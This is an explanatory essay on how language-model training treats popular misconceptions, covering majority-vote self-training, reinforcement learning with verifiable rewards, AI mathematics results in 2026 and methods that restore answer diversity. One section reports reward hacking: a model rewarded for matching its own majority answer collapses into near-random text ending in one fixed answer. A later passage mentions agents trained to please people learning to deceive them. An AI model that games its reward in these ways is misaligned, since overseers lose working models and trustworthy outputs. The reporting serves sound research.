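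Wilson and colleagues conclude that training on the majority answer should fail where errors are shared, as with widely held misconceptions. This remains a prediction because they trained on mathematics problems. Even on those problems, training on correct answers gave better final results than training on majority answers.

### When training reinforces the wrong answer

When a model is trained repeatedly on a single question, no other questions can offset its errors. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer then drives the most probable answer towards certainty, whether or not it is right. A KL penalty only slows or limits this. If A earns a reward of 1 and the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the probability of A in the best tuned model rises from 60% to 80%, and that of C falls from 10% to 5%. With a β of 0.1, the probability of A exceeds 99.99%.

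A model can also learn to give consistent answers without solving the problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for giving the most common answer among its own attempts. At first, it improved about as fast as a model trained on correct answers. When it was trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, its accuracy on other tests peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By then it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

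That behaviour earns the highest possible reward, because identical answers always match the majority. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes what looks like a milder version in a model trained on science questions. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a question about a spinning wheel, reasoning its way to the right result and then answering 0. This differs from repeating a popular myth, because hardly anyone would answer 0 to either question.

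Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the collapse, which can be detected by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found similar declines in three Qwen models, and kept training stable with a method that also uses rephrased questions. Rephrasing makes it harder to earn rewards through superficial agreement, but a model that has learned a myth will usually repeat it when the question is reworded.

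*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can earn rewards and gain votes in each round, and uses an outside tool to check answers and correct this problem. Such a check can identify a correct answer that appears in only a few samples, which a vote would miss.

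## Training against outside checks instead of human text

A majority vote on the 60/30/10 question picks A, the popular mistake, but a program that checks answers can pick out C, the correct answer, if it appears in even one sample. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such a program during training so that the model can later give C without the check.

### From one correct sample to near-certainty

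For each question, the model writes several answers, a program marks them, and training makes those that pass more likely and those that fail less likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define the reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is a set of software tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists proof validity and simulator scores as possible checks. How often people write an answer doesn't affect its reward.

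GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares the answers within a group. As *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, each answer's score depends on the average and spread of the group's rewards:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model answers eight times, giving A five times, B twice and C once, and only C earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so C scores +2.65 and every other answer scores −0.38. Training adjusts the parameters in proportion to these scores, which makes C more likely to appear in the next group of answers.

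By the preference-tuning formula for the best tuned model, training with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1 ends with C at 99.96%, up from 10%, and A still twice as probable as B. Likelihood training can't raise C above A and B like this, because it never makes a rare answer more probable than a common one.

But if none of the eight answers is C, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

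| Probability of C before training | Chance that C appears in 8 samples | Chance that C appears in 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

Anything that narrows the model's range of outputs beforehand therefore makes this training harder. For example, sampling at temperature 0.5 lowers the probability of C to 2% and the chance that it appears in a group of eight samples to 16%.

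The check also has to be independent of the consensus. A proof checker is independent because it applies fixed rules of logic. An answer key written by geologists in 1925 would have marked continental drift as wrong, and training against it would have entrenched their view far more firmly than imitating their textbooks. Even accurate observations can fit several answers. Galileo's observations of the phases of Venus rule out Ptolemy's system, but they fit Tycho Brahe's, in which the Sun still circles the Earth, as well as they fit Copernicus's.

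Checking only the final answer leaves the reasoning unchecked, as the title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) indicates. A solution with two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as a sound one.

### Whether the training adds ability

Since C has to appear in a sample before training can reward it, one could argue that the base model already had the ability and that training only brings it out. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. This is ordinary accuracy when k is 1, and when k is 128 or more it is roughly the share of problems the model can solve at all.

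An invented example with two problems shows how the two measures can disagree.

| Model | Success per attempt, problem 1 | Success per attempt, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models, with smaller differences. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts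 (pass@256) fell.

On the 2024 AIME competition, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. Training mostly made the model reliable on problems it had sometimes solved before, but also increased the number of problems it never solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. This sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing hardly ever passes every test.

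The loss of range resembles the narrowing that other kinds of post-training cause, and the obvious remedies did little to reverse it. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not restore its ability to solve the lost problems. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, which counts against the view that the penalty protects variety.

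In this comparison, likelihood training widened the range of problems a model could solve, while training against outside checks did not. A Qwen model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned through reinforcement learning, so the result does not show where its ability came from.

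Later work mostly accepts the measurements but disputes whether the limit is permanent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to training that commits the model to one approach too early on problems the base model solves only occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning supply no reward to learn from, and argues that a curriculum, meaning a planned order of problems, can take a model past the limits of its base model. This is plausible because practice on an easier problem could raise the chance of C on a harder one from one in a million to one in a hundred.

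Comparing totals can also hide gains. If training makes ten problems solvable and ten others unsolvable, pass@k doesn't change. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) therefore counts "newly solved" and "forgotten" problems separately, using 256 attempts per problem.

Another reply is that a new skill can consist of old ones. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites a paper whose subtitle states that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it completes the proof 37% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly count the proof as newly solved.

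So what counts as already in the base model depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random tokens would produce a correct solution, and they defend their limits as practical. That is reasonable for competition problems, but if the same limits were applied to longer tasks, much more would count as added by reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* compared rival explanations on hard competition problems and takes a middle position, stated in its subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make".

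Yue and colleagues also studied fairly small models and short training runs. They left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model, and suggested that models might need to interact with an environment over many turns to find anything new. Their results are good evidence about 2025 methods but a weak basis for predicting what the largest systems can do.

### Mathematics in 2026

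Mathematics is the best test of whether AI systems can go beyond the consensus, because an open problem has no known solution to copy and a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a function that governs the spacing of prime numbers equals zero.

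The largest single release came from OpenAI on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that the model attempted. Of the 372, 63% have full solutions and another 27% have solutions to special cases. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42%. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

When a model solves an open problem, there may be no majority opinion for it to copy or reject. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was one such problem. It concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided solids in any number of dimensions. The conjecture was that the shortest path along the edges between any two corners has a length that is at most a polynomial in the number of dimensions and sides. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), Gil Kalai recalls that he ran an open online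 collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove it, without success. OpenAI's model disproved it in November. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers had expected it to be true and others false, and that most would not have bet either way.

The Jacobian conjecture is a better test, because mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1939. It concerns maps that move points around according to polynomial formulas and change small volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can always undo such a map. In July 2026, according to 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, Claude Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. With u short for 1 + xy, it moves the point (x, y, z) to the point (P, Q, R), where

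P = u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)

Q = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)

R = x(2 − 3xy − x²z)

The map's volume factor is −2 everywhere, and the minus sign means that the map also flips orientation. Yet the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this with a few minutes of arithmetic, although nobody had found such a map in 87 years.

The doubt about the conjecture came from people, though. The mathematician Akhil Mathew had asked whether a counterexample could exist, and Alpöge gave the model the task of finding one. A model that leans toward the common view when asked neutrally whether a conjecture is true can still search well for a counterexample when asked to.

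Some of the results were proved in ways mathematicians had not expected. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that the function in the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros in a sizeable part of the region where mathematicians had not been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues cite the mathematician Frank Calegari's remark that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. Another paper settled whether any algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Earlier attempts had stalled on defining the whole numbers within the fractions by a certain kind of formula, and the model's proof avoids that step.

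It is less clear how new the ideas are. Leech and colleagues suggest that the zero-free result contains little that is original, since the paper reporting it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports finding one of his own favourite tricks in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", but he still calls both solutions deeply creative. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits the papers with "clever new ideas". Even if the solutions only recombine existing ideas, that does not support the critics' claim, because a combination that nobody has tried is not in the corpus.

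The systems did more than find counterexamples, which might seem to require only fast searching. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%.

These results refute the claim that a system built on a language model can't get beyond what people have already written, but they are much weaker evidence about likelihood training alone. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the results took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average, but doesn't describe how the company trained the model. Reinforcement learning, better prediction and more time to think could each explain much of the success. Pachocki's view that most ability comes from a better predictor would favour likelihood training, while critics could credit everything that came after it.

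No public experiment has given the base version of the same system the same problems, with a proof checker and a very large number of attempts. If the base version solved many of them, then imitation plus selection could have produced the results.

The check matters after training as well. A system that solves 372 problems out of 4,000 succeeds about 9% of the time, which is extremely valuable if a program can pick out the successes, but much less so if mathematicians have to read every failed attempt. Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Someone still has to check that this statement matches what mathematicians meant. That is easy for the zero-free result, whose statement takes nine lines, and harder for problems with elaborate definitions.

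### Treating what people write as evidence

Many questions have no outside check, though people have written a lot about them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a different way to use that text in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their main worry is that AI agents trained to imitate or please people may learn to deceive them. They describe an alternative, Scientist AI, that would explain what it observes and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own.

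In this design, a world model produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to ones that are simple and fit the data well. The theories have to explain why somebody wrote each sentence in the corpus. The writer may have written it because it is true, or because they held a common misconception, wanted to persuade, or copied an earlier author.

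The 60/30/10 question shows the difference this could make. Suppose there are two theories, that A is true and that C is true. Under both, the general public writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, because a familiar saying spreads whether or not it is right. Specialists write the true answer 90% of the time and each of the other two 5%.

A page by a member of the public is then equally probable under both theories, so even a million such pages are no evidence for either. A textbook that gives C is 18 times as probable if C is true as it is if C is false. Starting from odds of 100 to 1 against C, two independent textbooks that give C make it 76% likely, and a third makes it 98% likely.

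A model trained on likelihood with the same corpus would still give C a probability of only 10% in general text. Scientist AI could have learned the same facts about who writes what, but it would report the probability that C is *true*, which Wagner and Abend treat as a separate task from predicting text. It would weigh a statement by how much its appearance depends on whether C is true, so specialists could outweigh the public without a developer deciding in advance how much more they should count.

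The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. The second textbook adds almost no evidence if its author copied from the first. A third possible theory is that A is true and specialists share a mistake that leads them to write C 90% of the time. This theory fits the textbooks exactly as well as the theory that C is true, so more textbooks could never show which of the two is right. The answer then depends on how probable each theory seemed at the start.

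Preferring simple theories helps only when the false theory is more complicated than the true one, and Krestnikov's false rule for multiplication was about as simple as the correct one. For the geologists who rejected continental drift, the useful evidence would have been rocks, fossils and coastlines. A system that explained both those observations and the geologists' opinions might have found the right answer, but mostly because of the observations.

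In practice, no computer can go through every theory of why people write what they write, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate the averaging. An approximate system could miss the right theory entirely and still attach high confidence to its answers. Their paper is a research plan and doesn't report tests of a complete system, so we don't yet know whether the method would resist popular falsehoods better than an ordinary model.

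### Questions that no program can mark

When a model forecasts an event, such as an election or the result of an experiment, training can score the forecast once the outcome is known. The score can be the same logarithmic penalty that likelihood training uses, but the best forecasts then match how often events happen, regardless of how confident or mistaken commentators were. The bias toward popular opinion therefore comes from using human text as the target, not from the logarithmic penalty.

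Training on outcomes is slow because each question yields only one, and it can't be used for decisions whose alternatives nobody tried. For example, a government that raises a tax never finds out what would have happened if it hadn't.

Other questions have no future outcome to check answers against. Even in mathematics, a checker can't determine which theorems deserve attention. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to asking only what will happen to mathematics, because the question makes mathematicians spectators. He wants them to ask what they want to make happen, which leaves people to decide what is interesting. Training a model to share their taste would mean going back to human ratings, which would bring back the raters' preference for the familiar.

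A program can check only part of an essay on the causes of the First World War. It can verify the dates and quotations, but historians have to judge the argument. If developers reward only what the program can check, they train the model to get those details right but not to argue better. If they reward the historians' verdict, the model may learn whatever interpretation most of those historians hold.

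Checks are also of little use when many answers are acceptable. If the task is to name a tree, a program gives "oak" and "elm" the same reward, so the reward doesn't push a model that began by answering "oak" 95% of the time toward other trees.

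## Ways to restore a wider range of answers

Checking answers for correctness doesn't make them more varied. Researchers have tried to widen a model's range by changing the request, the training examples or the reward. Most of these changes work, but they are designed to produce different kinds of variety.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, also proposed a remedy that needs no training, called Verbalized Sampling. The user asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then draws one of them. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below a limit, such as 10%. Lowering the limit makes the answers more varied.

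They argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical reply to any request, so it answers a request for one joke with a familiar joke. They argue that if asked for a distribution of jokes, it will give a spread, which they expect to resemble the one the base model learned. As a check, they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for all the US states with probabilities. The probabilities, averaged over ten replies, were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text (a KL divergence of 0.12). When they asked for one state at a time, the answers were mostly a few states such as California and Texas.

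In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time. Post-training had cut the variety of Tülu 3 70B's poems from 45.4% to 10.8%, and Verbalized Sampling raised it to about 30%, or 66.8% of the base model's level. Variety with Verbalized Sampling was also about 30% after earlier stages of post-training.

Much of the gain comes from asking for a list, because a model that has just written one joke can take it into account and write a different one. The table shows this effect separately from the effect of adding probabilities.

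| Test | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of poems, rated by people from 1 to 4 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Variety of stories, same scale | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Variety of jokes, same scale | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Share of all correct answers found, for questions like "Name a US state" | 10% | 64% | 67% |

The probabilities help with poems and stories but add little in the other two tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also found that asking for a list of all the answers in one prompt gave a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. On requests taken from real chats, the best single model achieved 23.8% of the highest possible score for 50 different, good answers, and splitting the 50 between the two best models raised this to 25.6%. The gain is small, as one would expect if different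 models favour much the same answers.

Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories in one conversation made them more varied, but still clearly less varied than the base model's. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores the base model's parameters in some layers of the assistant. This widened the range of correct answers further, even when added to the prompting method Verbalized Sampling.

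*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports the distinction between describing a range of answers and sampling from it. It attributes the failure to sample correctly to post-training, which leaves the probabilities for a single answer far too concentrated. But a model's descriptions can be wrong too. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding that models mostly state confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. It also cites a test in which asking GPT-4 for four candidates instead of one made its stated probabilities more accurate on TruthfulQA but less accurate on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini was more overconfident in its stated probabilities than in the frequencies of its sampled answers, while GPT-5.4-nano showed the reverse.

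Verbalized Sampling's side effects look modest. Six models refused 97.5% of harmful requests when prompted this way, compared with 98.2% when asked directly. When another model graded the quality of stories, GPT-4.1's score fell from 59.7 to 54.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed level.

### Changing the training examples

More varied fine-tuning examples may widen a model's answers, at least for simple stories. Fortier and colleagues doubted this, but Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics, and found that the models' own stories were less varied when the training stories covered fewer topics.

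Collecting varied examples is hard, so Springer and colleagues designed a method that tolerates narrow ones, annotation-anchored training. It separates the choice of what to write about from the writing:

P(answer | request) = Σ R(tags | request) × Q(answer | request, tags)

The tags describe features of a text such as its topic, location and characters, and the sum runs over all possible sets of tags. During the first round of training, the model learns to write tags before each passage, which gives it R. The fine-tuning examples also have tags, but the developers leave them out of the penalty, so the model learns Q, how to write a good answer for given tags, without learning which tags are more common in the examples. When a user asks for a story, the model draws tags, such as Baghdad for the location, and then writes a story to match.

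For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the average entropy of the story labels was 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with this method, which therefore prevented about 85% of the drop. Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks was almost the same (62.3% against 62.4%). The main drawback is that developers have to add tags from the start. When Springer and colleagues applied the fine-tuning step to an ordinary base model, most of the benefit disappeared. They tested only small models, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a leading assistant.

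In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) start from an ordinary base model and change the training data. They collected more than 90 tasks with many valid outputs, including survey answers from different people, poems in a set form and draws from random distributions. Each training example contains a task description followed by a series of outputs in random order, and only the outputs count toward the penalty. The model must predict the first output from the description alone, so it gets the lowest average penalty by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it can also learn from the earlier ones.

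This is still likelihood training, and it widens the range of answers because the examples are varied. The table gives averages for three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The last row shows the distance from target distributions, such as people's survey answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Measure | Base model | Official assistant | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different valid answers in 100 attempts, given a description | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
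| The same, given three examples as well | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Distance from target distributions | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

Given three examples, the base model did nearly as well as the tuned one, so most of the range was already there. Without examples, the base model seldom produced a valid answer. Sorensen and colleagues also compared training on 3,900 sequences from these varied tasks with training on the same number from tasks that mostly test knowledge and ability. Training on the varied tasks gave 21.8 different valid answers per 100 attempts, compared with 12.7 for the others, which again suggests that the choice of training examples matters.

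The tuned models are worse than official assistants at ordinary tasks, and they often ignore instructions such as "in five words". On open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat, people did not judge the tuned models to be significantly better than a base model given suitable examples.

When the goal is to match a particular population, developers can train on that population's answers. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small assistants on three large opinion surveys. They measured variety with a collision ratio, where 1 means as varied as people and higher values mean less varied. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 example answers, all four stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer answers could reduce variety. The fourth model, which had started closest to human variety, reached a ratio of 2.22 on one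 survey before it recovered.

A ratio of 1 means only that the model's answers match one another about as often as people's do. The model could still give some opinions too large or too small a share. New questions may also be harder, as they were for GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning on the Baltimore survey.

Models don't always start with too little variety. Skobelev and colleagues also compared models' programs with people's solutions to the same problems. Two of the four models wrote more varied programs than people did, and fine-tuning on human solutions reduced that variety.

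### Practising random choices

Developers can also train models to choose at random. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes training twelve models on requests for one random number from a stated distribution. One version of the training used sampled numbers, and the other used the correct probability of every possible next token.

The skill carried over to ordinary words. Before training, Qwen3-14B said Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. Training reduced this to about 40%, still far above the 14% an even choice would give. The four cities Gemma 3 27B named most often fell from 74% of its answers to 15% or 24%, depending on the version. The models lost some accuracy on school mathematics problems. Two of the twelve gave more varied answers to open-ended requests, but the answers were worse.

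*Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to draw from the distributions they state. After training, the models' draws were closer to the requested distribution for kinds of distribution they had not practised, and most of this improvement remained when the prompt no longer listed the possible outcomes. But in an earlier test without such a list, on one unfamiliar kind of distribution, the distance between the draws and the requested distribution hardly changed (0.625 before training and 0.614 after), and the share of valid answers fell from 64% to 40%.

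### Rewarding answers that differ

Preference tuning normally takes the highest-scoring answer as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected example. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, instead take the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as the preferred example and the most typical of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one.

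They tested this by requesting random people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Distinct entries made up 24% of the original model's valid output, 9% after ordinary preference tuning and 54% after tuning with their method. They report the improvement over ordinary tuning as 45.6%, but that is the difference in percentage points, and the share of distinct entries was more than six times as high. In a second task, which asked for five words for a story, their method produced 74.6% more distinct words than ordinary preference tuning, and the average quality score was 6.4% lower.

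Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use reinforcement learning. Their method, DARLING, gives each answer in a group the reward

reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning

A separate classifier judges whether two answers mean the same thing. The table compares this reward with a reward for quality alone. To produce the win rates, GPT-4o compared the models' answers with those of a reference model.

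| Model and measure | Before training | Quality only | Quality × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, different answers out of ten | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | 31.9% | 48.7% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, different answers out of ten | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, win rate | 44.6% | 73.3% | 80.4% |

Variety and judged quality rose together, perhaps because generating more kinds of answer produces better ones. Li and colleagues also report gains on competition mathematics, with one attempt and with many. In one example, the original 70B model recommended Amazon all four times to someone shopping for a leather wallet. After training, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

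They multiply the two scores because, if they added them, one could dominate the other. Multiplying also prevents a wrong answer from earning a reward just for being unusual. Suppose a group of eight answers to the question where only C is correct contains five A's, two B's and one C. The share of the other seven answers that differ is 3/7 for each A, 6/7 for each B and 1 for C. If a program gives C a quality of 1 and the others 0, only C earns a reward. If the scores were added, each B would also earn 0.86, because most of the other answers differ from it.

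Without such a check, multiplying can reward false answers. If raters find all three answers equally convincing, C earns the most just because it is rare, and an equally convincing new falsehood that appeared once would earn as much.

### Which range comes back

These methods would produce different ranges of answers even if each worked perfectly. Suppose A, B and C are three equally good metaphors. Their shares in text are 60%, 30% and 10%, but in a survey 40% of people choose A, 35% choose B and 25% choose C.

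| Method, working perfectly | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list, then a random pick | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Verbalized Sampling, drawing by stated probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Reward for quality × difference, without a KL penalty | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Fine-tuning on the survey answers | 40% | 35% | 25% |

The reward for difference leads to equal shares because, when answers are equal in quality, the average reward is the probability that two sampled answers differ, which is highest when every answer is equally common. Equal shares suit someone looking for fresh metaphors, but they would badly misrepresent an electorate. Annotation-anchored training is meant to match the base model's range of answers, and Spectrum Tuning is meant to match whatever range the description implies.

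The tests also measured different things. Lanchantin and colleagues counted distinct names and words, which can change without the ideas changing much. The story labels, the classifier of meaning and the human ratings of poems and jokes come closer to measuring ideas.

Wright and colleagues measured the variety of factual claims a model makes about a topic, but none of these studies did. The closest evidence is that models give more of the correct answers to simple questions when asked for lists. There is better evidence that giving the model search results leads to fuller coverage of a topic, since the results can supply facts it would not have produced.

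For human opinion, the strongest evidence comes from Spectrum Tuning and from fine-tuning on survey answers. Verbalized Sampling also helped when Zhang and colleagues had models play people asked to donate to charity. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations fell from 0.39 to 0.20 or 0.25, depending on the method for choosing among the replies. But the average error for individual people fell only from 0.65 to about 0.63.

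### When more variety is a mistake

In the earlier example of a factual question whose correct answer is C, preference tuning with a strong typicality bias can leave an assistant that answers A 99% of the time and C almost never. If Verbalized Sampling fully restored the 60/30/10 split among A, B and C, a user who drew one answer at random, weighted by the stated probabilities, would get C 10% of the time. But a user who chose the answer with the highest stated probability would still choose A. Asking only for improbable answers would make C more likely to appear, but it would also produce errors on questions the assistant would otherwise get right, such as naming Marlowe as the author of *Hamlet*.

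Restoring the range can also reduce accuracy, because the most common answer is right on most questions. Suppose the correct answer makes up 60% of answers on nine questions out of ten and 10% on the tenth. A model that always gives the most common answer is right 90% of the time, while one that samples answers in proportion to how common they are is right 55% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues found that Verbalized Sampling did not reduce accuracy on 300 questions from SimpleQA. The top answer was right 32.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% for direct requests. They took the top answer to be the one with the highest stated probability, or the first one, so the test doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by drawing an answer at random. At least one of five answers was right on 44.8% of questions with Verbalized Sampling and 43.0% with direct requests, so the wider range added few correct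 answers here.

Variety is most useful when a person or a program, such as a proof checker, can pick out the good answers afterwards. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, lists Verbalized Sampling among the ways to generate more varied candidates for training, which should help reinforcement learning because it also selects good answers from the candidates. People searching for new ideas can accept many bad answers if the answers are easy to test. When many answers are good, as with metaphors or names for a character, they may not need testing at all.

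A simulated survey should give each opinion in proportion to the number of people who hold it. But if an assistant sampled its view on assisted dying from the same distribution, different users would get different views, and each would hear only one side. For moral disputes, a single answer that explains the main positions and the reasons for them usually serves users better.

When a question has one correct answer, giving different users different answers means that some of them get a wrong one, even if the spread of answers exactly matches the spread of human belief. A model that is unsure can state its uncertainty in a single reply, but the probability it gives must be the chance that the answer is correct, not how often people write it.
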